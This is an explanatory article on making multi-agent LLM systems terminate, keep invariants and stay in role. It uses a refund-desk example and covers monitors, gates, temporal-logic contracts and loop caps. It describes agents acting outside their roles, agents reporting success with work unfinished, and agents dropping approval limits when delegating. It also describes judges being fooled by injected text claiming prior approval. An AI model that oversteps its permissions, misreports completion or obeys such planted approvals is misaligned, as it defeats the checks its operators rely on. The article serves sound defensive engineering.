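# Making multi-agent LLM runs stop, keep their invariants and stay in role

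## What happens in a multi-agent run, and three ways it goes wrong

In a multi-agent LLM system, several large language models (programs that continue a text one fragment at a time) share a task and exchange messages about it. Developers build such systems for work with distinct parts, such as writing code and testing it, or reading a customer's complaint and settling it. An agent is one of these models with its instructions, its memory of the conversation and the tools it can call. A tool is an ordinary function, such as a database lookup or a payment. A conventional program called the orchestrator selects which agent acts next and relays messages and tool calls. A run is one execution of the whole system on one task, from request to stop. Its trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, results and state changes.

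*Position* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) describes the model inside an agent as stateless. The model keeps nothing between calls, so any continuity an agent has comes from earlier text that the surrounding software puts back into the prompt. At every step, the orchestrator builds the prompt from the agent's instructions, recent messages and entries from shared memory, a store that all the agents can read and write. The model returns text, which the orchestrator interprets as an action (a message to another agent, a tool call, a note in shared memory or a declaration that the job is finished). The orchestrator then carries out the action, records the result and picks the next agent.

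An agent's role is what its designer allows and requires it to do. In the model's context, that role is only one passage of text among others, and Perrier and Bennett warn that it can have less influence as more text is added.

### A refund team

For example, an online shop might hand its refunds to four agents: a planner, a checker and two payers. The shop sets three rules. A run must end within 40 steps, where a step is one action by one agent. Refunds in a run must never total more than $1,000. Only the payers may issue a refund, and only after the checker has approved that order and amount.

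The 40-step rule concerns termination, which means that a run ends, whether in success, a reported failure or a safe abort. The $1,000 rule is an invariant, a condition on the system's state that must hold at every step. The payment rule sets roles, and role drift is when an agent departs from its role during a run.

Suppose three complaints arrive, for $420, $310 and $150. The planner writes the cases into shared memory (step 1) and messages the checker about the first order (step 2). The checker looks the order up in the database (step 3) and records an approval for $420 (step 4). The planner then passes the case to a payer (step 5), which calls the payment tool (step 6). The other two orders take five steps each. The planner reports that the work is done, with $880 paid (step 17).

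In a second run of the same request, the checker finds no delivery record for the second order and asks the planner for a photograph of the damaged parcel. The planner has no tool that fetches photographs, so it replies with the order details. The checker asks again and gets the same reply. Each message looks reasonable on its own, but at step 40 the two are still repeating the exchange, and the third customer has heard nothing. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) defines non-termination as a lack of progress in a run that doesn't end within the configured number of steps. It lists deadlock, oscillation (as in the photograph exchange) and circular delegation as causes.

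The budget fails differently. Two complaints come in, for $600 and $500, and the checker approves both. The planner gives one to each payer, and the orchestrator lets the payers work at the same time. Each reads in shared memory that the run has refunded $0 so far and finds that its own payment fits under $1,000. Both pay, so the shop refunds $1,100. If the second payer had read the total a moment later, it would have found $600 and could have held back. Both payers kept to their roles. No later step can undo the breach, so the budget rule is what computer scientists call a safety property.

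For the last failure, suppose all four agents can call the payment tool and only the written instructions prohibit the checker from using it. When a payer is slow, the planner messages everyone that the last order needs closing, and the checker, which has just approved $150, makes the payment itself. The customer gets the right amount, the total stays at $880 and the run ends promptly, so a test of the outcome alone would pass it. Paduraru and colleagues split a role into allowed actions and obligations, and here the checker stepped outside its allowed actions. A payer would break an obligation if it paid because the planner had promised an approval, before the checker had given one.

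### The run as a random process

The same request gave a clean run and a loop. Paduraru and colleagues model this by treating the system as a random process. Slightly simplified, the model is one line:

aₜ ~ πᵢ(· | cₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". At step t, agent i draws its action a from a probability distribution π that depends on its context c. The system then draws its next state s from a distribution P that depends on the current state and the action. The state covers shared memory, every agent's context, the orchestrator's counters and the outside world, including the order database and the bank.

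The next state depends on everything, but an agent's action depends only on the part of the state that reached its context. This difference causes a lot of trouble. For example, the second payer's context still showed $0 when the first payment was already under way.

Small chances also add up over a run. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of taking a forbidden action at each step, and the steps are independent, about a third of 40-step runs will contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Real steps are not independent, because each action enters later contexts, so the figure is only a rough guide.

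How much a run's ending depends on these draws varies widely. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) took recorded runs, restored each at a point where an agent had made a local mistake, left the mistake in place and let the system carry on. When the original run had succeeded, the continuation also succeeded only 36.7 percent of the time for Magentic-One, a multi-agent system that browses the web and handles files, and every time for MathChat, a mathematics system given multiple-choice questions. Some of the Magentic-One result may reflect changes on the web between the two attempts, but either way, one success on that system was weak evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

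### Where the variation comes from

The most direct source of differences between runs is token sampling. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that can look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 respectively. Each probability is proportional to exp(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent. The probability of a lookup rises to 86.9 percent at T = 0.5 and falls to 45.3 percent at T = 2, where the probability of a denial rises to 7.9 percent. A different token in a chat often changes only the wording, but in an agent it can lead to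 a different tool call, whose result remains in every later context.

At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). This removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one ranks first, and the texts differ from that token on.

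Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

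Answers can also change for numerical reasons when a server reuses stored computation from an earlier prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found this even when every request was sent alone, so that batch size could not vary. Agents create many opportunities for such reuse because each step resends most of the previous context. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical noise matters most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. For the refund team, the risk is therefore highest when approving an order and querying it are both plausible, which is also when a flip does the most harm.

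Operators who run their own model servers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the server. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, an open-source server. SGLang also accepts a fixed random seed for each request, so that even sampled text repeats. The slowdown can also affect other users. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed determinism to a batch of ten cut the server's output by 56 percent. Customers of a hosted model mostly don't have this option. Some providers accept a seed but, as Hydari and Iqbal note, may promise only their best effort to make outputs repeat.

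Decoding settings don't control the other sources. Tool results depend on the state of the outside world when the tool is called. An order record may change, the payment service may time out, or a refund deadline may pass at midnight. Message timing determines what an agent knows when it acts, as with the two payers. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* that lead agents routinely filed their final result before the agents they had contacted replied, and that larger teams made this worse. A provider can also update a model or change its servers without any change to the customer's code. The same context is then given to a different π, so last month's tests no longer describe the current system.

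Even if an operator removed all of it, the team could still loop forever. Suppose the orchestrator saves space by showing each agent only the last four messages. After the checker and the planner have repeated their exchange about the photograph a few times, the context at step 14 is the same as it was at step 12. A deterministic agent gives the same answer to the same context, so step 16 matches step 14, and the cycle never breaks. Keeping the full history makes the contexts differ in length, but the replies can still repeat, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that greedy decoding is itself prone to repetition.

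Randomness can help a team escape a loop. If each two-step lap has an independent 10 percent chance of ending the exchange, most teams get out within 20 laps, though about 12 percent are still looping. Determinism makes a failure repeatable, which is useful for debugging but doesn't prevent it.

### How often the failures occur

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the standard catalogue of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Expert annotators identified 14 failure modes by reading traces, and the latest version of the study covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Step repetition, in which agents redo finished work, makes up 15.7 percent of the failures. Unawareness of termination conditions, in which agents carry on because they miss the signs that they should stop, makes up 12.4 percent, and disobeying the role specification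 makes up 1.5 percent.

The 14 figures add up to 100 percent, so each is a share of all labelled failures. They do not mean that one run in six gets stuck. The low figure for roles may understate role failures, because MAST has a separate mode for disobeying the task specification, at 11.8 percent, and an annotator might well choose that label for a payer that skipped the approval. A breach of the $1,000 limit would probably be labelled that way too.

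The larger problem is that the traces come from systems built on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models still repeat steps. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to agents carrying out investigations, step repetition was the most common failure for every model, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But for Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in 71 percent of successful traces and 59 percent of failed ones, so repetition alone is a poor sign that a run is stuck. *Blind Spots* (2026), which tested single agents on command-line tasks, also found repetition among the most frequent failures for every model. Small models repeated steps much more than the frontier model did, but "unaware of termination conditions" failures were about as common in both.

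The strongest models of 2026 seldom run out of steps but tend to stop too soon. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 tasks in which other agents' reports conflicted with the facts, and capped the number of steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash hit its cap of 20 steps on 89.2 percent of tasks, while Claude Opus 5 hit its cap on 0.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which had a looser cap and took 26.1 steps on average, hit it on 1.0 percent. Yet GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both failed more than 58 percent of the closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock or handing work to another agent. GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, at 28.7 percent, but often ended a run without finishing these actions. In the refund team, this would mean a planner reports success while one customer is still unpaid.

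The other agents in those tasks existed only as recorded messages, so two live agents could not trap each other in a loop. This still happens in live teams. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw lead agents ask the same peers again after being notified that those peers were unavailable. In teams that kept gaining members, this grew into endless rounds of inquiry without producing a result. Their scenarios were harder than a refund desk in one respect, because many of the agents worked for different owners and all kept private files. Still, two of their other findings apply directly to the shop's rules. Agents sometimes left out a price ceiling or an approval requirement when they delegated work. And no agent in any trace checked another agent's factual claim against the source, so a payer told that the checker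 had approved an order would very likely just pay.

Successful runs also contain hidden errors of this kind. Huang and colleagues, working mostly with older models, found at least one local mistake in 54.3 percent of the runs that reached the right answer.

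## Stating each property so that software can check it

All of those runs would pass a check of the final answer. To catch such mistakes, the shop needs contracts, which are rules about the run itself that are precise enough for a program to apply to the trace. A monitor is a program that reads the trace and reports whether a contract has held so far. A gate is a program between an agent and its tools that allows, changes or blocks each action before it takes effect. How much either program can do depends first on the contract's logical form.

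### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and if a run stops, its final state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a run satisfies the property if it is in the set.

In a safety property, every violation happens at an identifiable point and is beyond repair. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation β can bring back into P:

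σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σ[1..i]·β ∉ P

In a liveness property, no finite beginning is beyond repair. Whatever has happened so far (α), some continuation would put the run in P:

∀α ∃β: α·β ∈ P

The $1,000 rule is a safety property, but "the run eventually ends" is a liveness property. No finite trace can refute the liveness property, because however long the checker and the planner have discussed the photograph, one of them might still give up at the next step.

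| Requirement | Kind | Finite trace that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never total more than $1,000 | Safety | One ending in the payment that passes the limit |
| Only payers issue refunds | Safety | One ending in a payment by the checker |
| The run eventually ends | Liveness | None |
| The run ends within 40 steps | Safety | Any trace with a 41st step |
| Every approved refund is eventually paid | Liveness | None |
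| The checker eventually approves an order, and nobody pays for it before then | Safety and liveness combined | One with an early payment; endless waiting never shows up |

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A designer can therefore split any requirement into a safety part, whose violations can be seen in a run, and a liveness part, which needs an argument about progress.

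The shop's 40-step rule replaces "eventually ends" with something a program can check, but the two are not equivalent. In the clean run, each order took five steps, with one step before the first order and one after the last. At that rate, eight valid complaints would need 42 steps, so the rule would cut off a team that had done nothing wrong. The rule also accepts any ending within the limit, including one at step 1 or one at step 40 that leaves a customer unpaid. A team that does nothing breaks none of the shop's safety rules, so the shop also has to measure how much work gets done.

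### What an enforcer can do

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a program that watches a system step by step, and can intervene only by halting it, can enforce only safety properties. The program sees the steps so far but not the ones to come. If it allowed a violation that a later step might correct, the run could end before the correction. It therefore has to halt the system before the first bad step, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation of that rule has an identifiable first bad step.

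The mechanism is a small automaton that runs alongside the system and takes each proposed step as input. If the automaton has a transition for that input, the step goes ahead; otherwise the system halts. For the budget, the automaton's state is the total refunded so far, and a payment of v dollars has a transition only if total + v ≤ 1,000. This would have stopped the two payers from exceeding the budget, as long as the enforcer handled one payment at a time and added the $600 to the total before it checked the $500.

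An enforcer can't enforce some safety properties by halting the run. Software can detect a violation of "Every customer gets an answer within 24 hours", but halting the agents doesn't prevent one, because time keeps passing. If the shop changes the limit to 30 steps, halting the run does prevent a violation, though the customer still has no answer. Schneider also assumes that every relevant action passes through the enforcer and that the system can't tamper with it. If the agents can issue store credit through a different tool, a limit on the payment tool doesn't cap refunds.

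*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies enforcers that can also suppress actions and insert new ones, called edit automata. It requires an enforcer to be sound (whatever gets through obeys the rule) and transparent (a run that already obeys the rule comes through unchanged). An edit automaton can hold an action back while the agent continues as if it had been accepted, then release it once the sequence turns out to be valid. It can enforce "a confirmation follows every payment", which is not a safety property, by holding each payment until the agent issues the confirmation.

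Even an edit automaton can't enforce termination without a bound. Every finite beginning of an endless run would be acceptable if the run stopped there, so there is never a reason for a transparent enforcer to hold anything back.

Holding actions back also fails when an agent needs the result. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, an enforcer can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. A payer that needs a transaction number for its confirmation has the same problem. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a matching result for LLM agents whose tool calls are irreversible. If a gate has exact information and must leave compliant runs alone, it can enforce only safety properties whose state it can track. Ray's example of a rule it can't enforce is that a confirmation must follow every payment. The gate can't reverse a payment once it is made, and blocking it would disrupt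 a run that was about to send the confirmation. The shop could avoid the problem by giving the payers a single tool that pays and sends the confirmation.

A step cap also helps here because it makes every run finite. Ligatti and colleagues note that if every run is finite, an edit automaton can enforce any property that a program can decide, provided that an empty run satisfies it. For example, the payers could queue their payments, and the orchestrator could release the queue at the end if the whole run satisfied the property.

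### Writing rules in temporal logic

Many requirements concern the order of events. A common language for them is linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), which De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined in detail. It adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- X p: there is a next step, and p holds there.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
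- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step until then.

Let "approve" and "pay" stand for the approval and the payment of one particular order. The rule "no payment without an earlier approval" becomes

(¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

The second half covers orders that the checker rejects. Without it, the formula would require an approval in every run, because U is true only if its right-hand side eventually holds. The formula still lets a payer pay twice after one approval. Adding G(pay → ¬X F pay) prevents a second payment. G(pay → X G ¬pay) looks more natural but would be wrong, because it fails whenever the payment is the last step of the run, since X requires a next step.

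The rule "every approved refund gets paid" becomes

G(approve → F pay)

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses such formulas in ContrAgent, a system that checks agents' tool calls. After each step, a formula is permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied for now or violated for now. In the clean run, the checker's approval at step 4 leaves the payment rule violated for now, and the payment at step 6 ends the violation. If the orchestrator stopped the run at step 5, the violation would become final. ContrAgent's gate blocks only actions that would cause a permanent violation. When the session is about to end, the system reminds the agent of duties it hasn't yet fulfilled. The same contract can also be used to score a recorded trace.

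On a finite trace, G F p means only that p holds at the last step, even though it looks like "p keeps happening". This is because "eventually p" can only mean "p now" at the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi warn that LTLf is less expressive than it appears, and offer an extension, LDLf, that requires essentially no extra computation.

Rates are harder to state. Suppose the shop wants fewer than 1 percent of a run's steps to be blocked calls. LTLf can't express this, because an LTLf formula compiles to an automaton with a fixed number of states, which can't compare two counts that may both grow without limit. *Counting CTL* (2012) adds counts to a related logic, in which the condition is 100·#error − #steps < 0. Plain LTLf can express a limit over a fixed window, such as "at most five blocked calls in any 100 steps", but a list of the forbidden combinations of six steps would have more than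 a billion entries.

The window also matters for enforcement. A limit on the error rate over the whole run is not a safety property, because a long stretch without errors can bring the rate back under the limit after an early cluster. But six blocked calls within 100 steps permanently violate the windowed rule.

Building percentages into the logic can make it undecidable, which means that no program can determine in general whether a set of rules contradicts itself. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020), in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, proved this even for small fragments of LTLf when formulas can refer to most of the earlier positions. Measuring a rate on an actual trace still needs only two counters and a division. ContrAgent therefore keeps its counters in ordinary code and gives the logic only the result of each comparison, such as whether the number of calls is at most 5.

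### Three strengths of guarantee

A guarantee can hold on every run, with probability one, or with probability at least p.

A guarantee on every run holds whatever the models output. A gate that refuses payments over the limit provides such a guarantee if its code is correct and every payment passes through it. A step counter in the orchestrator also provides one.

A property that holds with probability one can have exceptions, but their total probability is zero. With the independent 10 percent chance of ending per lap assumed earlier, the photograph exchange outlasts n laps with probability 0.9ⁿ. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the team gets out with probability one, but no fixed number of laps is certain to be enough. The guarantee can fail if the chance of ending shrinks too fast from lap to lap. It holds if that chance stays above a fixed minimum, or if it declines slowly, as in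 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the chance fell tenfold with each lap, from 10 percent to 1 percent to 0.1 percent, about 89 percent of teams would never get out (0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … ≈ 0.89). Something similar could happen if each repetition in the context made the next one likelier. It is hard to see how anyone could rule this out for a real model, so this kind of guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest here.

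A guarantee that a property holds with probability at least p applies across many runs, so a monitor can't confirm it from one trace. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, cite a version called (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, which means that a contract holds with probability at least p over windows of k steps, with confidence 1 − δ. They add that the probabilities must be estimated again when the model changes. The refund team can be guaranteed to stop on every run, but can only be guaranteed with some probability to stop with every valid refund paid.

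Small risks per step add up, as in the 40-step runs earlier. If an agent complies 99 percent of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, a 100-step run has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent chance of finishing without a violation. For 99 percent of such runs to finish without one, the agent would have to comply at about 99.99 percent of steps.

Without independence, the same 99 percent compliance rate per step is compatible with almost any share of clean runs. For example, 99 percent of runs are clean if the violations all fall in the same 1 percent of runs, but none are clean if every run has exactly one violation. The chain rule of probability, which Bensalem and colleagues apply to successive layers of checks, doesn't require independence. It gives the exact chance of a clean run as the product, over all steps, of the chance that the step complies given that the run has been clean so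 far. A tester who wants to predict whole runs from steps should therefore measure compliance among runs that are still clean.

### Exact and judged predicates

All of this assumes that the software can recognize a payment or an approval. A yes/no test for this is called a predicate. The predicate can be exact for a tool call, because the call has a name and typed fields (values in a fixed format). If an agent calls a tool to refund $310 on order 2, ordinary code can compare the amount with the limit and the order number with the list of approvals. But a rule such as "never promise a customer a refund before approval" concerns the meaning of text. Checking it requires a judge, usually a classifier or another LLM, which can miss violations or block legitimate actions.

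Xiao and colleagues compared the approaches on SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Prohibited tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures, no enforcement | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second LLM judging each call | 24% | 98% |
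| Exact contracts | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work. The benchmark suits exact checks because it supplies the procedures as explicit constraints and numeric thresholds. On another customer-service benchmark, the researchers included only the 37 rules that could be checked from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out those that needed facts from the database. When they used contracts to find unsafe behaviour in recorded conversations, they described the cases the contracts missed as "semantic rather than procedural".

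An exact check can verify only what is in the record. The gate can verify that the checker approved $310 for order 2, but not that the parcel was damaged. Designers can make more decisions checkable by requiring agents to state them as typed calls. The checker then has to submit an order number and an amount instead of writing "looks fine to me". This lets the gate match the payment to the approval, though the approval may still be a mistake.

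### Whether a check on meaning can guarantee anything

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that a model acting as a judge can't guarantee security. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably shows who wrote which part. An attacker can imitate an instruction, or even the markers that set instructions apart. A judge that reads the same stream has the same weakness, so they conclude that some text will fool it with non-zero probability. In the refund team, a customer could end a complaint with "the checker has already approved this order", which might fool both the payer and a judge reading the payer's context.

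Their proof is only a sketch and comes close to assuming its conclusion, that an attacker can always find text on the wrong side of a learned boundary. A non-zero probability could also be as small as one in a billion. Even without the proof, nobody can certify a judge for every run, because nobody can test it on every possible text. Current judges are also easy to fool. When Ray added a 16-token note claiming an administrator's prior approval, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

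Bensalem and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering when each check runs. A check on a plan's meaning runs before anyone has looked at the current state of the world, so it can't establish that the plan fits that state. For example, a refund plan can pass this check and still be wrong because another desk has already refunded the order. They accept probabilistic guarantees but want separate checks at the stages where the relevant information becomes available.

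A guarantee can be useful without covering every run. Ray shows how to get such a guarantee from a fallible judge by conformal calibration. The developer collects known violations, has the judge score them and sets the blocking threshold so that the share missed is small enough to meet a target miss rate. If future violations resemble the sample, the average miss rate stays below the target, however good or bad the judge is. To keep the chance of an unsafe run of H steps below δ, the developer sets the target for each step at δ/H. This works even if the steps are not independent.

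This takes a lot of data because the standard formula allows for one more miss than the developer observed. With n known violations, the lowest miss rate the developer can certify is therefore 1/(n + 1). Keeping the risk to 5 percent over 100 steps means certifying a miss rate of 0.05 percent per step, which takes at least 1,999 known violations even if the judge catches all of them. Ray notes that calibrating on whole runs removes the need to divide the risk by the number of steps, H, but the developer then needs a sample of comparable runs.

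Ray also tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them violations. At a 5 percent target, every judge blocked everything. Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which left 17 or 18 violations, and the formula needs 19, so even a perfect judge would have blocked everything. At a 10 percent target, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of violations and blocked 78 percent of legitimate instructions. The 78 percent figure is also partly due to the small sample, which left no room for a miss during calibration.

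Blocking can change what an agent does next, and calibration on old recordings doesn't capture that. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without a gate that used a small model as its judge. The gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. An attacker who rewrites the text also breaks the assumption that future violations resemble the sample. Ray's guarantee then holds only if the developer has a proven limit on how much the rewriting can raise the miss rate.

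*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the judge's probability instead of reducing it to yes or no. Its method combines the probabilities along the run into a bound on the overall risk. A deployer can then consider that risk before blocking anything, but the bound is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it.

So the argument shows that checks on meaning can't guarantee a property on every run or against a capable attacker, though they could still give a probabilistic guarantee under stable conditions. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that exact rules also have a gap, since an agent with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones.

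*Sapien* (2026), a policy system for agents, sensibly combines exact code with a model's judgment. For the task "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", the code permits reading that file and sending one email to Alice's address. A model then judges only whether the email is a faithful summary. It can block an action that the code allows, but it can't allow one that the code blocks. The refund shop could use a model in the same way to judge whether a photograph shows real damage. The model would sometimes reject an honest customer's claim. If it wrongly accepted a dishonest customer's photograph, the shop might pay for an undamaged parcel, but the code would still limit refunds in that run to $1,000.

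## Putting a hard limit on every loop

The shop's 40-step rule guarantees an ending only if the orchestrator counts every repetition. Suppose the code that calls the model tries again whenever it can't parse the reply. If the replies stay malformed, the run can remain at step 12 indefinitely, because every retry happens inside that step. Or suppose a queue restarts any request that fails. Each run then ends within 40 steps, but the same three complaints can start new runs forever.

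A hard limit is a cap on steps, time, tokens or money that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. To guarantee that a run ends, a developer has to find every loop, limit each one as a whole, make the agents share one budget and decide what happens when it runs out. Each step also needs a timeout, because the step counter doesn't advance if a call never returns. With a timeout of 60 seconds per step, 40 steps take at most 40 minutes.

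### Exits that the model controls

Most agent loops have an exit condition, but it often depends on the model's output. In the usual design, the loop ends only when the model responds without calling a tool. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) describes such a loop for web searches in Bisheng, an open-source project. Each search makes the message history longer, and no code counts the calls.

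Such an exit does not limit the loop, because nothing forces the model to take it, and text from a customer can influence the choice. With a counter, the number of iterations left falls by one each time, whatever the model does. A loop that waits for a tool to succeed, an error to clear or the model to give a usable reply may also never end. In an NVIDIA sample assistant, for example, an empty answer makes the program add the message "Respond with a real output" and call the model again, with no cap on attempts.

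The main agent frameworks all let developers limit how many times a loop runs. The setting is called max_iterations in LangChain, max_iter in CrewAI and max_turns in the OpenAI Agents SDK. LangGraph has a recursion limit, and AutoGen has termination conditions, which can include a maximum number of turns. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight frameworks and found an iteration limit and a timeout in every one. But a developer can switch a limit off, set it far too high or attach it to the wrong loop. An AutoGen condition that ends the run when an agent writes a closing phrase still leaves the model in control of when to stop. Developers should set the limit themselves, because a default can change with an upgrade.

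### Finding the loops

Searching the code for loop statements misses many loops, because frameworks also build them from configuration. In LangGraph, a developer declares which step may follow which, and the cycle exists only in the resulting graph. In an AutoGen chat, two agents can keep replying to each other without a loop statement in the application's code.

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, which searches Python programs, without running them, for what they call infinite agentic loops. It first translates a program into a common set of facts: which lines call a model or a tool, what decides whether to continue, what adds to stored state, and which limits and exits exist. Built-in descriptions of eight frameworks supply facts that the code leaves implicit, for example that a framework can later call a tool the developer has registered.

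IAL-Scan builds a directed graph from these facts. Its nodes are model and tool calls, loop conditions, updates that make stored state grow, and the functions or workflows that contain them. An edge means that one node can lead to another, for example through a function call, a handoff between agents or a retry after an error. IAL-Scan then looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where each node can reach all the others, because every cycle lies inside such a group. The search ignores exits because an exit is only a way the loop might stop. IAL-Scan keeps a group if the agent's normal starting point leads to it and each pass through the loop does agent work, costs money or makes the state grow.

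Next, IAL-Scan finds the condition that decides whether the loop continues, then checks for a limit on that condition or on something that contains the whole loop. Suppose the shop added a reviewer that could send a refund decision back to the checker. A cap of 10 turns on the checker wouldn't limit how often the reviewer sent the case back, so it wouldn't count. IAL-Scan accepts a framework's default limit unless the developer has disabled it or the loop can bypass it. Finally, GPT-5.5 reviews the doubtful candidates and can only discard them.

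Hou and colleagues applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 GitHub repositories. Its graph analysis found 340 candidates in 264 projects, GPT-5.5 cut these to 74 reports, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. These included 17 retries without a cap, 16 tool-call loops and 14 conversations between agents with no limit on turns. Some loops had more than one cause. A tool's result drove the retries in 28 cases, and stopping depended on the model's output in 26. The reviewers worked from the code, so they confirmed only that the 68 loops could run without end.

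The study found that 91.9 percent of IAL-Scan's reports were correct, but it didn't measure how many such loops the tool missed across all the repositories. When the researchers had a coding agent and GPT-5.5 alone search the same 264 projects, the extra alerts led them to seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They didn't check the other 6,285 repositories this way, so the 47 affected projects, 0.7 percent of the total, are a minimum. IAL-Scan also excludes loops whose lack of progress isn't visible in the code. It would not flag the photograph exchange, because the 40-step limit covers it.

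To see what each part contributed, the researchers removed one part at a time:

| Version | Candidates | Reports | Confirmed failures found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Without framework descriptions | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the filter for agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| Without the check for limits | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without the filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
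| Without GPT-5.5's review | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The framework descriptions and GPT-5.5's review clearly prevent most of the false alarms. The differences in failures found are less reliable, because GPT-5.5's decisions varied between runs. Three runs of the complete version found 68, 64 and 60 failures. The third run gave 70 reports and 60 confirmed failures, the same as the version without the check for limits. That check removed only 25 candidates, so GPT-5.5 was probably rejecting many of the same ones. The graph analysis gave the same candidates every time, an average of 1.3 for each of the 264 projects, so a developer checking one project could skip GPT-5.5 and read them all.

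### Small limits multiply

Suppose the developer has now put a limit on every loop. The outer loop allows 10 rounds, each round starts 5 sub-agents, each sub-agent can take 10 turns, and each turn can try its model call 3 times:

10 × 5 × 10 × 3 = 1,500 calls

One request can cause 1,500 model calls even though each limit looks small and none is exceeded. If the last setting means three retries after the first attempt, the total is 2,000. Another level of sub-agents would multiply the total again. The run therefore needs one counter for all model calls, whichever loop makes them.

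Even a limit on calls can allow a surprising number of tokens, because each call usually resends the earlier context. If the first prompt has c tokens and each step adds d more, n calls process

nc + d·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With c = 2,000 and d = 1,000, 40 calls process 860,000 tokens and 80 calls process 3.32 million, nearly four times as many. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe attacks that exploit this growth. An attacker pads a tool's output with useless text, and the agent pays for that text again in every later prompt. A cap on the size of tool results keeps d small.

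### Fast and slow runaways

In the fastest of the well-documented cases, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business, describes the case, and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial-services company had given the agent access to its billing databases to reconcile a ledger. When the agent met a corrupted empty value, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the error. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions, with no attacker involved.

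The average call cost about $3.30, so a cap of 200 calls would have stopped the agent at roughly $670. A billing alert might not have stopped it at all. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud records a model call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. Alerts on the calls themselves are quicker, but the agent keeps running until somebody or something acts on them.

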